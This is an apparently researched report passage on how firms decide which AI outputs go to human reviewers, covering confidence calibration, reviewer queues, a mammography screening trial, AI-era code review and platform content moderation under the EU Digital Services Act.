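Research mathematics is an extreme example of a hard test. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a leading model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open problems. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine problems (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Still, it tended to give higher estimates to the problems it went on to solve. A randomly chosen solved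 problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, though that figure is very uncertain with only nine solved problems.

A firm can correct bad probabilities more easily than a bad ranking of cases by confidence. If only 10% of the answers the AI gives with 60% confidence are right, the firm can treat 60% as 10%. This requires a random sample of checked cases at each level of confidence, preferably with separate corrections for different kinds of case. If reviewers can handle only 100 cases a day, the firm can send them the 100 with the lowest confidence, even without correcting the probabilities. But no correction can help if the AI's confidence is as high for its errors as for its correct answers.

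A ranking that is right 71% of the time is not very good for this purpose. If an AI with a 4% error rate ranked its own answers that well, the least confident fifth would contain a little under half of its errors (assuming its confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width). This is slightly worse than the second row of the table, where the trigger is cheapest only when an error does between $191 and $706 of harm.

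Companies also sell "decision models", which choose from fixed options and give a probability for each, so a firm can measure their calibration directly. Artificial Analysis scores these models by how well they would do if they answered only when their probability was above a threshold and passed the question on otherwise, averaged over every possible threshold. This is a sensible way to compare models for general use, but a firm whose threshold is 98.25% needs good estimates near that level, and a model can have a high average score without them.

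### Letting the AI decide when to ask

Many agents either act or ask for help without ever stating a probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family make that choice. Each model first received the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. It then made a prediction, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or whether people would find a comment toxic, and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

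The models differed widely in how readily they escalated cases to a person. By the researchers' estimate, GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91%. Two models would have escalated more than half the time at any level of accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted how readily it would escalate, so a firm that changes models could find its reviewers suddenly idle or overwhelmed.

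The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated when it was given no accuracy figure. The model appeared overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. These estimates are indirect, since a model might escalate for reasons other than low confidence.

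Instructions helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as escalating, the best policy was to escalate whenever accuracy was below 75%. GPT-5-mini followed this policy in 65% of cases by default, and in 87% when the prompt stated the costs and the model had more room to reason. A small Qwen model trained to write out the calculation got almost every case right, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. Without the accuracy figure, it got only about 84% right, because it used a made-up figure. Ordinary software can do the calculation, which is one multiplication and a comparison. Estimating the chance of error is harder, and training a model to do the calculation doesn't solve that problem.

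A firm could improve its estimates by learning from its reviewers, but it learns only about the cases it sends them. If the AI is wrongly confident about some type of case, those cases never reach a reviewer, so nobody discovers the mistake. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that has this problem and must also allow for busy experts, whose queue delays their verdicts. The AI's reliability at each confidence level is unknown at the start, and the method uses a deliberately low estimate of it, which favours sending cases to experts until there is enough evidence to stop. This should work for a confidence level that has rarely come up, but if the AI's accuracy changes later, only continued checks on cases that aren't sent to experts would reveal it.

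### One radiologist or two

The best test of an escalation trigger in medicine is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the trial, an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

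The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. If the other 10% went to two readers, there would be 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, a reduction of 45%. The measured reduction was 44.2%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026). Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

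The main test was whether the AI group would have more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. If the single readers were missing cancers that a second reader would have caught, many should have appeared as interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93.

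This is the fall of 12% in the AusDoc headline, but it could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI system if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more, and they could. The trial therefore shows that the trigger saved nearly half of the reading without a large increase in missed cancers, but it doesn't show that the trigger reduced them. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so finding the extra cancers did not lead to more false alarms.

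The higher detection rate is harder to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some may never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, as Sánchez points out. It also can't separate the effect of the trigger from that of the marks on the scans. The marks may have helped single readers find cancers they would otherwise have missed. If so, a firm that copied only the trigger would get worse results.

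In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, so a wrongly low AI score removed only the second reader. The remaining radiologist could still find the cancer, although Sánchez cites smaller studies in which people's accuracy fell sharply when the AI had missed one. Most triggers for AI services leave unflagged cases with no reader. Sánchez describes a trial in which one such system checked 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease and identified 87.2% of those with it, so it wrongly cleared about one in eight patients who had the disease.

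## When can a person review the work later?

After deciding which cases a person should see, a service has to decide when. In asynchronous review, which happens at a different time from the AI's work, the service can hold the output until a reviewer approves it, or release it at once and reverse it if the reviewer finds an error. Holding the output makes the customer wait, but it prevents the harm from every error the reviewer catches. If the service releases the output first, it stays fast, but a wrong output can do harm until somebody finds it.

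Holding an AI's output for review causes no delay if nobody needs the output yet. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about companies that use Claude Code, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and had three code changes ready for him in the morning. He had finished work for the day, so the wait until morning didn't delay him. If the agent had needed his approval for each command, it would probably have stopped soon after he left.

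### Small increases, long queues

Usually someone is waiting, and the wait depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random and review times vary. If the reviewer can handle μ cases an hour and λ arrive, the average case takes 1/(μ − λ) hours from arrival to decision.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
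|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 99 |

Going from 8 to 9.5 cases an hour increases the reviewer's load by only 19% but quadruples the time it takes to get a result. At 9.5 cases, the reviewer has three spare minutes an hour to clear the backlog that builds up when several cases arrive together or one takes unusually long. If a customer could get the same work from a person in an hour, the AI service would be faster at 8 cases an hour and slower at 9.5, even though the AI takes seconds.

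If 11 cases arrive every hour, the reviewer never catches up. After 40 working hours, about 40 cases are waiting, and a new one waits roughly four hours for review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes can have serious consequences, would give each person who submits work an allowance and attach a cost to anything above it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, lists other remedies. A firm can add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, block that type of action, or refuse requests by default.

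A firm therefore needs to consider how many reviewers it has when it chooses an escalation trigger. If an AI produces 40 outputs an hour and the trigger flags 20% of them, the reviewer gets 8 cases an hour and decides each one, on average, half an hour after it is flagged. Making the trigger slightly more cautious, so that it flags 24%, raises that average to two and a half hours.

Real queues can be faster or slower than this. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average turnaround at 9.5 cases an hour would be 63 minutes instead of two hours. If agents delivered their work in bursts, the average would exceed two hours. The reviewer can also take urgent cases first. If a fifth of cases are urgent, at the same overall rate, those take about 13 minutes on average and the others take nearly two and a half hours.

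A small service has to choose between slow review and paying reviewers to wait. At 9.5 cases an hour, adding a second reviewer cuts the average time per case from two hours to about eight minutes, but each reviewer is then idle more than half the time. Large services have an advantage because their reviewers can share a queue. Ten reviewers who share 95 cases an hour are as busy as one reviewer with 9.5, but the average case takes only about 16 minutes.

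*Queue & AI* (2026) adds that errors the reviewers miss can return to the same team as complaints, audits or repairs. In the running example, 1.2% of outputs are still wrong after review. If all of these come back and each takes an hour to fix, 9.5 cases an hour create almost seven minutes of repairs on top of 57 minutes of review, so the reviewer can't keep up. Reviewing faster may not help. Cutting the average review from six minutes to five saves nine and a half minutes an hour, but if the catch rate falls from 70% to 30%, repairs take up nine more minutes.

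### What an error costs before someone finds it

If a service releases outputs before review, the expected harm per output is

chance of error × (harm per hour × hours until someone finds and reverses the error + harm that cannot be undone).

Suppose an AI sets prices in an online shop and gets 4% of them wrong. A wrong price loses the shop $20 an hour, plus a one-time $50 that it can't recover. If a reviewer reads each price five hours after it goes live, every error they catch has already cost $150. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors, or 2.8% of all prices, so releasing before review costs an average of $4.20 per price. The errors they miss do the same harm whether review comes before or after release, so they don't affect the choice. The shop should release first if holding a price for five hours would cost it more than $4.20.

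The case for holding is stronger when the reviewer is faster. If the reviewer gets to each price within six minutes, releasing first still costs about $1.46 per price, nearly all of it from the $50 that the shop can't recover. Holding a price for six minutes would rarely cost that much. The case is also strong when most of the harm is permanent. If a wrong price did $1,000 of permanent harm, releasing first would cost $30.80 per price with the five-hour delay before review.

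Harm can build up unevenly. A colleague may read a tactless email within a minute, and after that a reviewer can do little except suggest an apology. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet may do no harm for a week, then a lot once people copy it into other reports.

A backlog is also easier to overlook when the service releases outputs before review. Customers complain when they have to wait for a held output, but if the output is already in use, customers aren't waiting, and a longer queue gives errors more time to do harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, how quickly reviewers approve cases, and how many planted errors they catch. The age of the oldest unread case is just as useful to track when review comes after release.

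### How to make later review safer

The most direct way to make later review safer is to provide a way to undo the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect. Reviewers also need the authority to reverse the mistakes they find. Software is well suited to this because developers record their work as commits, small bundles of changes that they can reverse later. But reversing a faulty commit doesn't recover customer data it has already exposed, and reversal gets harder once other code depends on the commit.

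A service can limit the harm from a mistake by acting on a small scale until a person has reviewed the case. A company can show a new feature to 1% of its users, or a pharmacy can dispense three days' worth of tablets while a doctor reviews the case. In the shop example, if only 1% of customers see a wrong price, the loss falls from $20 an hour to about 20 cents.

A service can also delay only the irreversible step. The AI can prepare a payment today and schedule it for tomorrow, or move files to a folder that the system empties after 30 days. Some of the companies in Vorwerck's article place similar limits on risky actions. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the agent send emails or Slack messages without approval. At the payroll company Gusto, an engineer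 checks every action by hand when working on live systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their experience shows which precautions careful users take but not how well those precautions work.

Batching saves reviewers time when cases share a background. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to learn the background and six minutes for each case, ten cases take 80 minutes in one sitting and 260 minutes in ten separate ones. But if cases arrive around the clock and the reviewer does one batch a day, the average case waits 12 hours before the reviewer starts. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes asking an AI to sort a batch of proposed code changes by risk, then spending a few minutes on the safe-looking ones and much longer on the rest. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 13% of the developers used AI to decide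 which proposed changes deserved their attention.

User complaints can serve as an escalation trigger after release. If a reviewer would otherwise find each error after a week, and half the affected customers complain within an hour, the average time to discovery falls by almost half. But people complain only if they notice the error and want it fixed. A customer who receives too large a refund will probably keep quiet, and few social network users appeal when a moderator wrongly leaves their post up. The firm still needs to review a sample of the cases nobody complains about.

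### Is review the bottleneck in software?

Software developers have used both designs for years. A developer usually submits work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main version of the program. If the change causes trouble later, someone can undo it. AI has greatly increased the amount of code waiting for review, and several studies have measured the effects.

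*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an early trial of the work developers do before a colleague sees their code. Researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR studied 16 developers working on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

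Checking the AI's work accounts for a little over half of the slowdown. According to Becker and colleagues, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Without that 9%, the tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than without AI. The trial measured time spent working, not time spent waiting for a colleague, so it can't show whether review queues were a problem.

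Those results are now mainly of historical interest. In a later trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, though both estimates are also consistent with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. The gap may arise because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. However, people's estimates were badly wrong in the first trial, and the later figures don't separate review from other work.

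Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised the number of commits by 180%, but releases, which are finished versions for people to use, rose by only 30%. The 180% includes agents that work on their own, but the 30% doesn't, because those agents can't publish releases. Without them, commits rose by about 140%.

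Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A large increase in code therefore adds little to finished software unless people also do more of the work that follows. They got the estimate by fitting a simple model to the results for autocomplete, the oldest of the tools, and they don't claim that the model describes exactly how software is made.

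Review is only one possible bottleneck. With agents that work alongside a developer, lines of code changed rose by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests opened by 65%, and releases by 20%. Most of the drop from 741% to 20% therefore happens before a reviewer has anything to read. Some of the extra lines may be wordier code. Between the pull request and the release, developers also test the software and decide whether it is ready. Demand may be a limit too, since the number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

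The best evidence on review itself comes from one software company. In June 2025 its technology chief told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the work of 802 developers there. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By comparing developers before and after they started using AI, the researchers estimate that AI increased pull requests by about 46%, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

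The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while its reviewers increased only 1.5-fold. The company coped largely by using less human review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments grew by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

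Careful review also slowed down. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, even though a much smaller share of changes got this kind of review. This is strong evidence that review capacity was a bottleneck at this company. The company had unusually generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may not see such a large increase in output.

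Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be reading less closely. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for those that didn't. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

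It is harder to tell whether the reduced human review did any damage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But developers revert a change only after someone finds a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. However, the extra fixes could have been for old bugs, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

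Osmani cites much worse figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. As teams used more AI, the number of incidents per pull request more than tripled, and merges without review rose by 31%. Osmani warns that Faros has a commercial interest in such findings. Both sets of results could be right, because an incident can harm users without leading to a revert. A company could learn more by having experienced developers read a random sample of the changes that nobody reviewed.

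## What has content moderation shown about partial review?

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts break a platform's rules and what to do about them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's 2023 figures of about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month. Reviewing every post would have required each reviewer to judge about seven a second. Large platforms have therefore used partial review for years, and EU law now requires them to publish figures on how well it works.

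### From upload to appeal

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes automated systems that screen each video before it appears. If they find no violation, the video goes live. They remove videos that they identify as violations with high confidence, mostly in clear-cut categories such as nudity, and send less certain cases to a moderator, who decides. TikTok says over 96% of the content its automated systems removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it.

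A video that passes the first screening can still reach a moderator later, either because a user reports it or because the system sends it for another check once many people have watched it. The number of views is a sensible reason for another check because harm grows with the audience. If TikTok removes a video and its creator appeals, the appeal also goes to a moderator. Platforms can also have people check samples of past decisions to estimate how often the automated systems are right.

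Human review also exposes moderators to disturbing material, a drawback that the running example left out. TikTok says the number of videos its moderators removed for shocking or graphic content fell by 60% over 2024, as automated systems handled more of them.

### Which posts deserve a moderator's time?

According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically estimate how harmful each post is and apply two fixed thresholds. The system removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to moderators.

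This can waste moderators' time, because posts with the same estimate can differ in how much a person would add. Suppose every post in one group is mild spam that does one unit of harm. The AI can remove them all, and a moderator would add nothing. In another group, 90% of posts are jokes worth one unit each to their readers, and 10% are real threats that do 20 units of harm each. The average net harm is 1.1 units per post, so the AI would remove these posts too, including nine jokes for every threat. A moderator who can tell them apart would add 0.9 units per post by keeping the jokes.

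Fixed thresholds also don't account for how many posts are already waiting for review. Under Lykouris and Weng's method, the system sends a post to a moderator only if the expected benefit of a review outweighs the delay it would cause to other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. Moderators therefore review many doubtful posts on a quiet day, but only the ones where their judgement matters most during a surge. Lykouris and Weng prove that the loss from relying on AI alone, or on people alone, can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. With their method, the loss grows no faster than the square root of that time.

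The AI learns only from the posts that moderators judge, so the method also prioritizes some posts of a kind that the AI can't yet reliably sort into keep or remove. It lets only one such post wait at a time, so that training doesn't use up the moderators' hours. Lykouris and Weng tested the method only in simulations and assumed that moderators always judge posts correctly.

### A thousand moderators

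In its report for July to December 2025, required by the EU's Digital Services Act and quoted by Social Media Today, TikTok said it had removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the violations without human review, and TikTok confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as correct. That makes about 105 million automated removals. If 2.4% of them were wrong, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million pieces of content in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

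People could have checked all of these removals. At an assumed 30 seconds each, the work would take about 875,000 hours, or roughly 1,000 people working full-time for six months. TikTok's moderation staff for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in its August 2026 report, according to Social Media Today. That reduction is more than twice the number of people needed for the check. Moderators could also check posts after removing them, so that harmful posts would stay down in the meantime and the delay would affect only the creators.

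It is less clear whether the check would be worth the moderators' time. Moderators who caught 70% of the wrong removals would have to review about 60 removals, which takes half an hour, to correct one. That seems worthwhile for a video that somebody spent a day making, but probably not for a one-line comment. Moderators would also restore some posts that were correctly removed. If they did this with 1% of the correct removals, they would put back about a million posts that break the rules, along with about 1.8 million that don't.

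Reviewing every upload, by contrast, is impractical. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first three months of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, which implies about 37 billion uploads. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take about 680,000 full-time people, while checking only the 178 million automated removals would take about 3,300. The volume of uploads therefore doesn't explain why nobody reviews the removals.

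The estimate of 2.5 million wrong removals may be too low. In its first EU report, TikTok (2023) judged the accuracy of its automated systems by the outcomes of user appeals. If it still does, a wrong removal that nobody appealed counts as correct. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos in early 2026, equal to 4.8% of the number it removed. That is twice the error rate it reported for the EU, but the two figures cover different places and periods, and probably different kinds of content, so both could be right.

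Comparisons over time are also difficult. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025, with an accuracy of 99.2%. Reported removals then quadrupled in six months, probably because TikTok began counting more kinds of content, such as comments. The fall in accuracy to 97.6% may therefore not mean that the systems got worse.

### Why do so many appeals succeed?

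Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years under the DSA, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This does not contradict TikTok's error rate of 2.4%, because the 30% is a share of the decisions that people appealed, across many platforms, while the 2.4% is a share of all TikTok's automated removals in the EU.

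People presumably appeal more often when they believe they did nothing wrong. The table shows an invented example with a million removals, 2.4% of them wrong.

| | Wrong removals | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 24,000 | 976,000 |
| Share that users appeal | 17.5% | 1% |
| Number of appeals | 4,200 | 9,760 |

If moderators judge every appeal correctly, they reverse 4,200 of 13,960 decisions, or 30%. But the other 19,800 wrong removals stand because nobody appealed them.

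An appeal lets the affected person escalate a decision to a human moderator. Appeals add little work for moderators, who see only 1.4% of removals in this example, and they let the user supply context that the AI lacked. But like other complaints, appeals don't reveal errors that nobody reports, so the platform still needs to check a random sample of removals.

Some disputes go on to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 about platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Where the Centre could see the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of about 2,900 cases. The rate was 52% for content that platforms had removed and 63% for content they had left up.

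These cases are even less typical than ordinary appeals. The Centre overturned 41 of the 83 TikTok removals it reviewed, or 49%, but 83 disputes are far too few, and too unusual, to show how many of TikTok's more than 100 million removals were wrong. In another 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform didn't supply the content and the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting those would raise the Centre's overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but a default decision doesn't show that the platform misjudged the content.

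The Centre is too slow to prevent much harm. It took 65 days on average to decide, and by then most people who were going to see a post had seen it. Platforms also don't have to follow its decisions. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes it reviewed about posts that platforms had left up, and the Centre knows of only a handful in which the platform followed its recommendation.

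The disputes can still show where moderation is weak. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the cases from digiQ, a Slovak group. Most of these posts were hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or never assessed. The group chose which posts to dispute, so the 84% is not an error rate for Slovak posts in general, but platforms have good reason to check a random sample of them.

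### Harmful posts that stay up

TikTok's 97.6% measures precision, the share of removals that were correct. It does not account for harmful posts that the platform leaves up. A system that removed only the ten most obvious violations would have perfect precision. Recall is the share of all violations that the system removes, and accuracy is the share of all its decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave a post up.

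*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported for their automated systems in the second half of 2025. The table shows four of them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
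| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed nearly half the violations. This is possible because very few posts are violations. If 0.5% of posts broke the rules, a system that removed nothing would be 99.5% accurate. YouTube's recall is so low that the company is probably counting something different from the other companies.

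TikTok's reported recall equals the automated share of its enforcement. TikTok seems to have divided the violations its systems handled by all the violations it found, which leaves out harmful posts that neither the systems nor the moderators noticed. If another 112 million violations stayed up unnoticed, the true recall would be about 46%, but TikTok would still report 93.8%.

A platform can find violations that everyone missed by drawing a random sample of views and having people judge what users saw. The share of views that show a violation is called prevalence. Sampling views is better than sampling posts because it gives much more weight to a threat that a million people see than to one that nobody sees. In 2021, YouTube estimated that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules. At 30 seconds a view, one person could judge 10,000 views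 in about two weeks. The sample would contain about 17 violations, enough for a rough estimate. The platform could improve the estimate by sampling suspicious views more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this.

Prevalence estimates depend on who judges the sample. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta reported that nudity and graphic violence had become more prevalent on Facebook and Instagram, as had bullying on Facebook. It attributed the increases largely to changes in reviewer training and procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta could test that explanation by having the retrained reviewers relabel some of the old samples.

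### YouTube without its moderators

The pandemic created something close to an experiment in removing human review. In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let automated systems remove more videos without a person's approval. In most of these cases it didn't issue a strike, a penalty that can lead to a creator losing their channel, so a wrong removal did less damage than usual.

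In *Responsible Policy Enforcement During Covid-19* (2020), YouTube said it had to choose between removing too little and too much, and chose too much. Removals rose from about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second. In violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted more mistakes, removals more than tripled.

Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded doubled from 25% to 50%. YouTube therefore reinstated roughly 160,000 videos, up from about 40,000 the quarter before. Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so the higher success rate probably reflects more wrong removals rather than a change in who appealed. If 166,000 of the appeals would have happened anyway and succeeded at the earlier 25% rate, about three-quarters of the rest succeeded.

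In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human moderators. Removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter.

Without its reviewers, YouTube could no longer send a doubtful video to a person, so it had to either remove the video or leave it up. The episode doesn't show how many wrong removals the loss of reviewers alone caused, because YouTube also chose to remove more doubtful videos, and people's use of the site changed during lockdown. The appeals also don't show how many harmful videos the stricter policy stopped. The AI systems of 2020 were much worse at understanding context than today's language models, so the results might be different now.

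### Meta's higher threshold

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta kept automated searches for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less serious ones, it would wait for a user to report the post, and it would require more confidence before its systems removed anything. It also began using language models to provide a second opinion on some decisions.

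Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, each with an 85% chance of breaking a rule. Removing them all would take down about 150 innocent posts, while leaving them all up would keep about 850 violations online. Removal is clearly better if the violations are terrorist videos. If they are mild insults, the platform might reasonably leave them up until somebody complains. But users report only what they see and dislike, so a hateful post in a group whose members all enjoy it may never reach a moderator.

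By the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that about one in ten removals was a mistake. It also reported these mistakes as a share of all posts, which gave a much lower rate of less than one in 1,000. Kaplan's earlier estimate of one or two in ten removals was too loose to show for certain that the error rate had improved. Meta also relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, so a post that had counted as a violation might no longer count. This makes it hard to tell from prevalence figures whether users saw more harmful content after the change.

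In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies for moderators and more on AI, including tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). RTÉ reported that the AI would take on work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, though people would still review some posts. Meta said it would deploy the new systems only after they consistently outperformed its current methods, according to Social Media Today.

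Meta seems to be moving quickly from human to AI review. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* relays a Financial Times report that language models have already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and that AI should handle nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save money for its AI investments, but Meta denies this.

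Meta's condition is sensible, since keeping a moderator who is less accurate than the AI would protect nobody, but there is little published evidence that the systems meet it. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reports early tests in which AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation with 60% fewer errors. These are the company's own results for one kind of violation, and they may not apply to satire or political speech. As AI takes over the reviews, Meta will also have fewer human decisions to use for checking and retraining the AI, unless it has people judge random samples.

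### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA allows automated moderation and sets no maximum error rate. It also does not specify how much a platform must spend on moderation, according to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*. Platforms must apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, and disclose how they use automation and how accurate it is.

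The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of automated system, and the largest must break these figures down by official EU language. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and how long this took. The largest platforms report every six months and undergo an independent audit at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

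Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages in the first reports under these rules, published in February 2026. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, which can hide poor performance in a minority language. Platforms must also record individual decisions in a public database, but these records often disagree with the reports. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contains only 169 million. X recorded almost all of its decisions there as made without automation and on the same day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

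Under the DSA, an AI can remove 105 million posts without anyone checking, but a person must be involved if a user complains. A platform that removes a user's content must tell the user, explain why, and let them challenge the decision. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't make those decisions by automated means alone. In a preliminary finding, the Commission said that Meta had not given users a compliant way to challenge its decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

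The law doesn't specify how closely the person must look. A moderator who glances at an AI's recommendation and approves it might satisfy the wording, though the experiment with Claude Code's testers suggests that such a glance can catch little. Moderators who handle appeals have more reason to pay attention, because the decisions they review are more likely to be wrong. Platforms have reversed nearly one in three of the decisions that users appealed, while by TikTok's figures only about one in 40 automated removals is wrong.

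## What has telehealth shown about partial review?

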